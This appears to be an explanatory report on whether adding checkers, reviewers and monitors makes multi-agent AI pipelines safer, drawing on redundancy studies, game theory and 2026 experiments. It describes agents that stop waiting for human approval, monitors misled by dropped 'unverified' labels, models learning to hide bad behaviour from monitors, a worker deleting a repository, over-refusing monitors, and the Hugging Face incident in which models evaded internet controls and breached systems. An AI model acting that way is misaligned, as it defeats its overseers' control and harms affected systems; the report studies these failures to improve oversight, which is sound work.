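In Braess's example, drivers changed their routes when a new link opened. When a new checker joins a pipeline, the others may change how carefully they look, which also breaks premise 3. In Radpour's laboratory example, a careful person notices 80% of the hazards and the AI system notices 70%. If the person relaxed and noticed only a third, the two together would miss 20%, as many as the careful person missed alone, so adding the AI system would bring no benefit. If the AI system noticed only 20% of the hazards, its benefit would disappear as soon as the person slipped from 80% to 75%. A weak second checker is therefore the most likely to do harm in this way.

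### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Engineers add backups so that a system keeps working when one part fails, but guards, unlike mechanical backups, know about one another. Sagan describes three ways adding protection can backfire.

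A common-mode error is a fault that disables all the components at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a jet. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine also fails on 10% of flights, which is far too high for real engines. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine, 8% with two, 12% with three and 15% with four. If only 5% of failures spread to the other engines, three would be best. According to Sagan, Boeing made a similar calculation for its 777 and found that two engines were safer than three or more. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new guard could be an insider who helps the attackers.

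Backups can also fail together without damaging each other. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too big to handle. An identical backup took over and shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.

Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which guards do less because they expect others to do the work. Guards shirk only if they know about one another and have something to gain from doing less. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. Overcompensation makes a system less safe only if the added risk outweighs the protection.

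Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if hot gas leaked past the first. Four managers at Thiokol, NASA's contractor, at first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and both failed. Some other writers blame the decision on pressure to launch on time, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's procedures had gradually made abnormal risks seem normal.

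The online shop could overcompensate too. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of the commands that would damage customer data. If the team then lets its agents run 15 times as many risky commands on the live database, the damage rises by half. The team may have good reason to accept that in return for getting much more work done. But it may also overestimate the monitor and accept more damage than it intended.

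### How strong would shirking have to be?

Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's warning does not show that sites should stop hiring guards. In Sagan's numerical model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each is 0% effective. Bunn also started with a lone guard at 75%, but multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions with guards succeeding independently.

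| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | more than 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, the second guard helps. Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible because many facilities use large guard forces, so their operators evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero after a few guards. But Bunn says no public data showed how strong the effect was.

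Larger groups can also make each member more effective. Guards at some American plants told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were outgunned, and Bunn expects that a stronger force would be more willing to fight. More guards also make it possible to require two people for critical tasks, so that one insider can't act alone. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among twenty would matter much less. However, Bunn adds that performance can decline for reasons other than shirking, since a site that expands quickly may overwork its guards, train them less or check their backgrounds less thoroughly.

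Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps hiring guards until it reaches a target level of security. Insiders alone could make security fall, because the site hired faster than its managers could supervise. Shirking alone did not lower security, but it made the site hire more guards to reach the same target and worsened the problem of insiders. Overcompensation alone did not lower security in the main run, but eventually did in longer runs.

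The result for shirking depends on the site continuing to hire guards. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard is 70% as effective as before when there are 20% more guards than needed, and 60% as effective when there are 50% more. Total strength therefore falls to 84% of its original level (1.2 × 0.7) in the first case and 90% in the second, and recovers fully only at about 1.7 times the original number of guards. If shirking were really that strong, a team that added one or two checkers and stopped could end up worse off. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed these figures, so the simulation is not evidence that shirking is that strong.

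### Pilots, reviewers and mock attacks

People sometimes rely on a check that nobody has made. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who were supposed to identify a pair of helicopters independently. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

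More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, and it still crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers, and suggests that fewer would have had a better chance of finding it. The case can't confirm this, because nobody knows what a smaller group would have found, and the reviewers could have missed the switches for another reason, such as working from the same wrong drawing.

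Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three. When a safeguard gets in the way, the most dedicated workers may bypass it to get the job done, for example by propping open a locked door. A reviewer that delays every patch may give developers the same reason to bypass it.

Bunn proposes measuring the effect of group size in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already have to undergo. However, the guards know when an exercise is happening, so they are least likely to shirk while someone is measuring them. Tests of AI agents would have the same weakness.

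### The volunteer's dilemma

People can shirk without being lazy or making a mistake. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to help the whole group, but everyone would prefer someone else to volunteer.

Suppose n checkers each decide, without seeing what the others do, whether to inspect a patch. A checker who inspects it loses c. If nobody inspects it, every checker loses a larger amount, v. Assume for now that one inspection is always enough. A lone checker will then always inspect the patch. When there are several, each would rather leave the work to another, but if they all do, each loses v.

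The game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which every checker skips the patch with the same probability q. A checker chooses at random like this only if both options are equally good. Checking costs c. Skipping costs v only if the other n − 1 checkers skip too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. So

c = v·qⁿ⁻¹, which gives q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody checks is qⁿ, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). In the table, c is a tenth of v. The last column, explained below the table, is calculated without assuming that one check is always enough.

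| Checkers | Chance that each one checks | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks | Faults missed if a check finds only 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% | 9% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% | 12% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks a patch approaches c/v, here 10%. The average number of checks per patch barely rises after the third checker joins. In equilibrium, each checker's expected loss is exactly c, the same as if it checked every patch. Ten checkers therefore have the same total expected loss as if they all inspected every patch, yet 7.7% of patches get no inspection.

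A lone checker does best here because its check never fails. Suppose instead that a check finds a share r of faults, that misses are independent, and that each checker's loss is proportional to the faults that get through. A check now saves r·v if the other checkers would all miss the fault. By the same reasoning, a share (c/(r·v))^(n/(n−1)) of faults gets through whenever checkers sometimes skip. With r at 70%, two checkers both inspect everything, because the second check still saves more than c. Three checkers sometimes skip, but they miss the fewest faults, and even ten miss far fewer than one does. So with imperfect checkers, the first additions reduce the number of missed faults, and later ones undo part of that gain.

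The prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer also depends on how the group shares the burden. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that it still holds when only one of those who come forward has to act. But in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden on each volunteer falls quickly as more people volunteer, and a larger group can then be more likely to succeed. *Redundancy and Reliability*, which builds on Sagan to model free-riding, likewise finds that a system with more backups can be less reliable, but need not be if people reduce their effort only slightly when others join.

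Coordination can remove the problem. The game has n other equilibria, each with a different player as the only volunteer. Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't reach these without coordinating. A pipeline can coordinate its checkers with one rule that names the agent responsible for each patch. The other checkers then save their effort or inspect something else.

### Would AI agents relax?

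For the dilemma to apply to AI agents, checking must have a downside that an agent tries to avoid. A language model doesn't get tired, and the operator pays for its tokens. An ordinary test suite doesn't choose whether to run. But an agent with a token limit has less left for its own task after checking another agent's work, and training that rewards short answers could teach a model to stop checking early. Even when checking has no downside for an agent, it might check less carefully because its training text describes many people who do so when they know a reviewer will follow.

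The agent must also care about the shared result and know about the other checkers, since it can't leave work to reviewers it doesn't know exist. The formula also assumes that each checker chooses randomly and independently, but copies of one model with the same prompt tend to choose alike, as Ezaki and colleagues found with their two servers. If ten copies each skipped 77% of patches, as in the table, but always skipped the same ones, 77% of patches would go uninspected instead of 7.7%.

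No published experiment seems to have compared the quality of agents' first drafts on the same tasks with and without notice that a reviewer follows, so the central question appears untested. Tanveer's experiment could not have detected a change in draft quality, because every reviewer judged the same finished solutions. Such designs are good for comparing reviewers, but holding the worker's effort fixed means assuming the part of premise 3 that is in doubt.

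### When an unchecked claim looks checked

AI agents can rely on one another's work without trying to save effort. In the pipeline from *Silence Is Endorsement*, the monitors made a decision on every request. But a summariser and a memory agent often dropped a note's "unverified" label, which left the monitors without the information that nobody had checked the authorisation.

A separate test removed the label without using a summariser. Both versions contained the same requests and the words "this action is authorized", but the labelled version also named the planner agent as the source of the claim.

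| Monitor | Approval of risky requests with no claim | With the claim marked unverified | With the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% |

The first four monitors were more cautious when they saw the label than when it was missing. Qwen2.5-3B trusted the claim even when it saw the label, so preserving the label would not have helped. Most of these models are small, and all are much less capable than current ones, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

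Memory agents lost the warning label more often than summarisers did. Two language models judged 60 summaries and 250 memory notes without knowing which system had written them. The summarisers presented the claim as fact in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and the memory agents in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. No attacker was involved, and the agents dropped the label while shortening text.

A better summariser helped less than we might expect. With Llama-3.1-8B as the summariser, the warning's wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but monitors still approved 43–48% of risky requests, compared with 53–58% with the weaker summariser. The summaries often stated first that the action was authorised and added at the end that verification was not available, and the monitor no longer treated this warning as a reason to doubt the claim. In a small test on notes that had lost their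 warning, adding a fixed label at the end lowered approvals by only 15 to 27 percentage points.

Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation also had mixed results. It removed the effect of losing the label in two Qwen models and increased it in a third. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests, even when their authorisation was verified. *Silence Is Endorsement* recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as a separate data field, which the monitor reads directly. Summarisers could then rewrite the prose without changing the field. This seems sensible, but the study did not build or test it.

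### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

A pipeline can also divide its decisions so that harm occurs only if several agents fail. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) formalize this idea in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before that outcome, the agent could have guaranteed that no harm would follow, whatever the others did. A decision process has k-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

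In their example, six factories take turns to dump one load of waste each into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and each lake is within reach of four factories. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. One agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. The first agent can protect the fish by putting one load in each lake, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads. The second agent can protect the fish in the same way. If fish die, both agents had a way to save them, so the process has two-oversight.

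More agents don't necessarily mean more oversight. In a smaller example, three factories each dump one load into one of three lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If three agents choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is responsible. If they choose in turn, the last agent can prevent harm unless the first two have already made it unavoidable. If one agent controls the last two factories, it can always prevent harm by sending their loads to the two empty lakes, so someone is always responsible if fish die.

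Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, then some division among exactly k agents does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. The algorithm assigns each decision point a level, which is roughly the number of bad choices that still separate it from harm. A point where harm is unavoidable gets level 0. At any other decision, at least one option keeps the level from falling, and no option lowers it by more than one. The algorithm gives all decisions at level 1 to one agent, all at level 2 to another, and so on up to k. If the process starts at level k or higher, it can reach harm only by passing through every level from k down to 1, and at each of these levels a different agent could have stopped the descent. If it starts below k, no division achieves k-oversight.

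Under the definition, a reviewer's responsibility in the online shop depends on its powers. Suppose the harm is that a faulty patch gets merged. If the reviewer can only advise, it can't prevent the merge, so only the worker is responsible. If the reviewer can block the merge, the worker and the reviewer are both responsible. With two reviewers, each can be sure of stopping a patch if both must approve it, but neither can if one approval is enough.

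Mohsen and Naumov argue that two-oversight protects against one unreliable or rogue agent. This protection works only if the other agent uses its power to prevent harm. In the pipeline with the lost label, the monitor could have refused every risky request but didn't know which ones to refuse. Having several agents who can each prevent harm also recreates the volunteer's dilemma if checking is a burden to them, so the proof that k agents are enough is welcome.

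The definition also leaves out false alarms unless the designer counts blocked work as harm. A monitor that refuses everything always prevents the harm of a risky action. One monitor in *Silence Is Endorsement* refused nearly everything while the label was visible.

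## Checkers as a source of new failures

A checker that can stop harm can often cause it too, because it has access to the system it protects, may have authority over other agents, and has faults of its own. Premise 4 assumes that a checker cannot do harm, but engineers had seen checkers cause harm long before anyone built AI agents.

### A safety plate and a security update

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium. Late in the design, engineers added zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel to protect it if fuel melted. In October 1966, a piece of this lining came loose, and the sodium carried it against the inlets of the fuel assemblies, where it blocked the coolant. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, but the reactor did not run again until 1970.

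CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has access to almost everything but an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company released a file of new detection rules that made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. A bug in the program that checked such files before release had let this one through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

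This was a common-mode error in Sagan's sense, because one fault disabled all the machines at once. Such a checker can reduce average damage and still make matters worse. Suppose the online shop runs on ten servers, and attacks disable each one for one day a year, always on different days, while the other nine carry the load. A monitor on every server would prevent 90% of these attacks, but each year there is a one in ten chance that a bad update to the monitor stops all ten servers for a day. The average loss falls from ten server-days a year to two, one from attacks and one from updates, but the shop now closes for a day about once every ten years. If a day with no servers costs more than 90 times as much as a day with one server missing, the shop is better off without the monitor.

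### Perrow's argument and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow discussed Fermi 1 in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A safety device adds another part to the system. If any two parts can interact, adding a tenth part creates nine new possible pairs, and the designers may not have thought about all of them. An automatic device can also tighten the coupling by acting before anyone has time to question it.

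Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, people watching each other's work, and a willingness to report mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations.

Letting a checker stop a process is much less dangerous when stopping leaves the system in a safe state. Many people can be allowed to stop a landing partly because the pilot can usually fly round and try again. A monitor that stops a payment halfway may leave a customer charged for an order that doesn't exist, unless the software can undo the charge.

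Neither side has conclusive evidence. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell how often others with the same habits had accidents. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen but not how often, which makes his theory hard to test. Teams that run AI pipelines may also find the carriers' example hard to copy, because they often change their models and prompts before they have much experience with the old ones.

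### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Perrow's worry about unplanned interactions has a mathematical counterpart. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In their construction, one agent sends a number, such as 7, to a second agent and then stops. The second agent runs a dangerous program if it has received a 7, and otherwise stops immediately. Each agent is safe alone, because the first only sends a number and the second never receives a 7, but the dangerous program runs when they are combined.

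A list of approved agents can't solve this. Suppose there are two senders, one for 7 and one for 8, and two matching receivers. The 7-sender is safe with the 8-receiver, so a list that allows every safe pair must include both. The 8-sender and the 7-receiver must also be on the list for the same reason. But the list then allows the 7-sender to work with the 7-receiver, which is unsafe.

The second agent passes its test only because nobody sends it any messages. A stricter test would require an agent never to run a dangerous program, whatever messages it receives. Franco and Gershenson show that even this isn't enough, because harmless steps by different agents can combine into a harmful result. In the online shop, one worker might let customers add discounts together while another introduces two 50% codes. Each patch is acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who sees only one has no reason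 to object, but together they let customers order for free.

A monitor that reads everything can see such combinations but still has to recognise the danger. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking some programs that lack it. Limits on time and memory make the problem solvable in principle, but the worst case would still take an impractical amount of computing. A monitor meant for all possible programs will therefore miss some dangerous ones or raise false alarms. A monitor that reads everything also needs very broad access, and broad access is what made CrowdStrike's error so damaging. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when agents belong to several organisations, failures can arise beyond any one organisation's controls. Nobody may then be in a position to run such a monitor.

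The proofs use agents designed to fail, so they don't show how often real combinations fail. Franco and Gershenson claim only that complete verification is impossible, not that safe agents are. However, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites at least one real case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the company's monitoring failed to detect what a group of agents was doing as a whole.

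### Agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this property can also disappear when agents work together.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. The table gives agent 1's expected result, then agent 2's.

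| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. Agent 2 likewise prefers to wait if agent 1 scraps, so each agent is corrigible alone. But if agent 2 waits or launches, agent 1 does best by launching, and agent 2 then does best by launching too. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch without asking, although both expect to do better if both wait. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

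Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does, so it doesn't affect which option the first agent prefers. But a small departure from this is enough to break the result. In one version, an agent waits for approval if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits when it is alone. If acting together adds 0.15 and the agent believes the other will act, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it prefers to act without asking.

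The values of a worker's patch and a reviewer's changes are unlikely to simply add together, because the changes matter only through their effect on the patch. A team therefore can't assume that a worker that waits for human approval will still wait after a reviewer joins. But the model differs a lot from a real pipeline. Its agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and never update their beliefs, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models.

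### The same model in different arrangements

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements, using the same harmful requests, ordinary tasks and scoring for each. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, an old model. "Harmful" is the share of harmful requests that the system carried out in full, and "ordinary" is its success rate on ordinary tasks.

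| Arrangement | Browser: harmful | Browser: ordinary | Coding: harmful | Coding: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 10% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58% |
| Planner that sees the result of each action before the next | 3% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70% |
| Coordinator with two specialists | 38% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48% |
| Four specialists in a fixed order | 16% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56% |
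| Four specialists who delegate freely | 7% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54% |

On the browser tasks, the team with two specialists carried out 3.8 times as many harmful requests as the single agent and did slightly better on ordinary tasks. Anyone comparing the two on ordinary performance alone would have chosen the more dangerous system. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the specialists saw only narrow instructions, so no agent judged the whole request. The browser agents refused more often when they could all see the full goal and delegate freely.

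The planner that saw each result before choosing the next action is the closest arrangement in the table to constant supervision. On browser tasks, it carried out fewer harmful requests than the lone agent (3 versus 10 out of 100), though the difference could be due to chance. On coding tasks, it carried out more than twice as many as the lone agent. The worst coding arrangement was a fixed sequence of agents for design, coding, review and testing. The reviewer clearly did not make this pipeline safe, but the study didn't run the same sequence without one, so whether the reviewer helped or hurt is unknown. The study also didn't include dedicated safety monitors, so its results are not evidence that monitors do harm. They do show that dividing up the work can weaken safety, which is a reason for caution when adding any agent.

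Letting agents see more of each other's work did not reliably reduce harmful completions. As agents saw more, harmful completions fell consistently in one of six comparisons with GPT-4o, rose in two and showed no clear effect in three.

The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 carried out at most 3% of harmful browser requests and about 1% of harmful coding requests in any arrangement. It completed 5 of 44 harmful desktop tasks when working alone and 7 with a planner and a single executor, a difference too small to mean much. Hagag and colleagues credit strong safety training, but greater capability alone may not be enough, since researchers reported in May 2026 that more capable worker models raised the success rate of attacks.

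### Defences that get in the way

A defence can also make honest agents work together less well. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated groups in which an attacker controlled one agent and harmful instructions spread to others. Two of their defences gave agents false memories of having handled such instructions safely, and two gave them general safety instructions. These defences reduced both the spread of harmful instructions and the number that agents carried out, but tended to make the group worse at collaborating.

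One likely reason is that a cautious agent mistakes legitimate messages from other agents for attacks. If the shop's planner changes the expiry date of the discount codes, a cautious worker might treat the new instruction as an attack and keep the old date. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do. The experiment tested defences that made the agents themselves more cautious, so it did not measure the effect of adding a separate monitor.

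Monitoring can also change agents during training. Anderson warns that if a monitor penalises bad behaviour that still earns high rewards, models may learn to hide it instead of stopping.

### What the Hugging Face incident says about monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Franco and Gershenson report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

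The incident offers some support for the idea that groups can be less safe than their members. Anderson describes an agent that decided to continue partly because its peers were participating. But he also notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have strengthened bad behaviour without creating it.

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence against monitors, because OpenAI had switched off much of its usual protection. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company regularly tests its models without the filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure their full capabilities. For the tests involved in the incident, it had also disabled the monitoring designed to catch an agent acting outside its test environment. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections OpenAI uses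 in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both are OpenAI's own judgements, made after the event.

Some monitoring was still running, however, and it worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had already noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. On this evidence, people failed to act on warnings they had received.

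The account of how staff responded to those early warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July, after both warnings.

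The incident is better evidence against premise 4 if we count the evaluation itself as the checker, because the evaluation helped cause the harm. OpenAI ran it to find out how dangerous the models were, and reduced their safeguards to do so while the models could still reach real systems. Anderson describes a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a real software project during a security test. OpenAI now plans to more tightly confine the code that runs in its research systems, expand monitoring, and strengthen its response to alerts.

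## How to test and place a checker

OpenAI's evaluation could do harm because the agents in it could reach real systems. Replaying saved work is a safer way for a team to learn much about a checker.

### Give every checker the same work

In a paired test, the team saves a batch of the worker's outputs and runs the rest of the pipeline twice from each one, once with the checker and once without. Tanveer tested reviewers this way, so no reviewer could do better just by happening to get better drafts from the worker.

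Pairing also gets more out of a small sample. If a reviewer has no real effect on accuracy, a changed result is as likely to be damage as a repair. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Tanveer's reviewer from another model family made 12 repairs and did no damage, which would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tries, counting 12 cases of damage and no repairs as equally uneven. Self-review made 9 repairs and damaged 3 answers, and a split at least that uneven would happen 15% of the time. Had Tanveer used one set of 100 problems without the reviewer from another family and a different set with it, a gap at least as large as 52 against 64 right answers would have arisen by chance about 9% of the time.

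However, replaying saved drafts doesn't show whether adding a reviewer would create a queue or make the worker less careful. The reviewer gets each draft only when it is ready for it, and the worker has already finished the drafts.

To test premise 3, the team needs new runs, with each task assigned at random to one of three pipelines. The first has no reviewer, the second has a reviewer that the worker doesn't know about, and the third has a reviewer that the worker's prompt mentions. If first drafts are worse in the third pipeline, the worker is relying on the review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% correct drafts, the team would need about 1,100 tasks per pipeline.

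Prompts about checking can change how a worker behaves. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks across seven coding models. Reminding workers to check their edits cut their output by 14–25% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. One worker told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and failed a task that it passed without the instructions. These workers were checking themselves, so the results don't show how they would react to a separate reviewer.

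### Spend the checker's tokens on the worker

A checker that improves results can still be a poor use of money. A budget-matched test gives the checker's tokens to the worker instead, for longer reasoning, self-checks or extra attempts.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) carefully compares a multi-agent design with a single agent. The experimenters chose the multi-agent design before they saw the main results. This matters because the best of many designs usually owes part of its lead to luck. They measured the design's average tokens per case, then tuned the single agent on separate practice cases until its token use was within 10% of that figure.

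The budget should include every model's tokens. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o did as well checking a small model's answers as answering the questions itself, and used 193 tokens per question instead of 483. But those figures seem to leave out the tokens the small model used to produce 64 answers to each question.

Zhang and colleagues' results favour a separate checker, although the budgets they compared weren't exactly matched. When the pipeline rejected the worker's finished work and told it to continue, accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points and cost rose to 1.60 to 1.76 times the original. A separate critic raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost, including revisions. The critic was a cheap model, which helps explain the lower cost. Using four critics instead of one added another 3.1 points but raised the total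 cost by a third. The study used only 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, also tried spending the money on extra attempts. Their worker, MiniMax-M2.7, attempted 500 software repairs.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Worker compares three options at every step | 75.3% | 3.35× |
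| Three full attempts, then the same model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50× |
| Small checker compares options at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09× |

In the last method, a small model scored each proposed action, and the worker suggested alternatives only when the score was low. The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, and Zou and colleagues counted the small model as free. The cost comparison is more convincing, since checking every step more than tripled the cost without solving more tasks. At least one of the three full attempts succeeded on 82.2% of tasks, so extra attempts could have helped a lot if the model had been better at picking the successful one.

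### What to record

Overall accuracy doesn't explain why a checker helps or fails. The following records do:

| Record | How to obtain it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs and damage | Score the work before and after review | A small net gain can hide a lot of damage |
| Ignored critiques | Count objections that change nothing | A bad reviewer can look safe because the worker ignores it |
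| False alarms | Count objections to correct work | They use up time even when they do no damage |
| Misses | Plant known faults | Nobody notices most natural misses |
| Slow cases | Record the time within which 99% of tasks finish | An average can hide long delays |
| Skipped checks | Count empty, late and unreadable verdicts separately | They can look like approvals |

A reviewer with a favourable ratio of repairs to damage can still lower accuracy. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a reviewer of agents' tool calls corrected 36.8% of errors and introduced new ones at a rate of 11.7%, which the paper presents as a benefit-to-risk ratio of 3.1 to 1. If the 11.7% is a share of the calls that were originally right, then by the break-even formula for reviewers, this reviewer would reduce the accuracy of any worker that is already right more than 76% of the time.

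Planted faults are useful because many natural faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Suppose a correct patch makes the shop's discount codes expire on 31 October, and a tester changes only the date, to 30 October. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses small edits like this, plus a control that changes only the style. If a reviewer objects to the restyled patch as often as to the faulty one, it is probably reacting to signs of editing.

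The worker must also be able to do the task without the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) plants a fault only after the agent has solved the clean version, and separately reports runs in which the agent never used the faulty fact. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares each faulty run with a clean run of the same task. Even with these precautions, the miss rate can be misleading if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. A team can reduce this problem by copying faults from its own past incidents.

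### Why rare harms need so many runs

If a pipeline causes harm in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After n runs without harm, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a claim that a rate is under 1% needs 299 clean trials. A claim of under 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000, or about 47,000 if one run causes harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a monitor halves a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a test would need about 470,000 runs with the monitor and as many without it.

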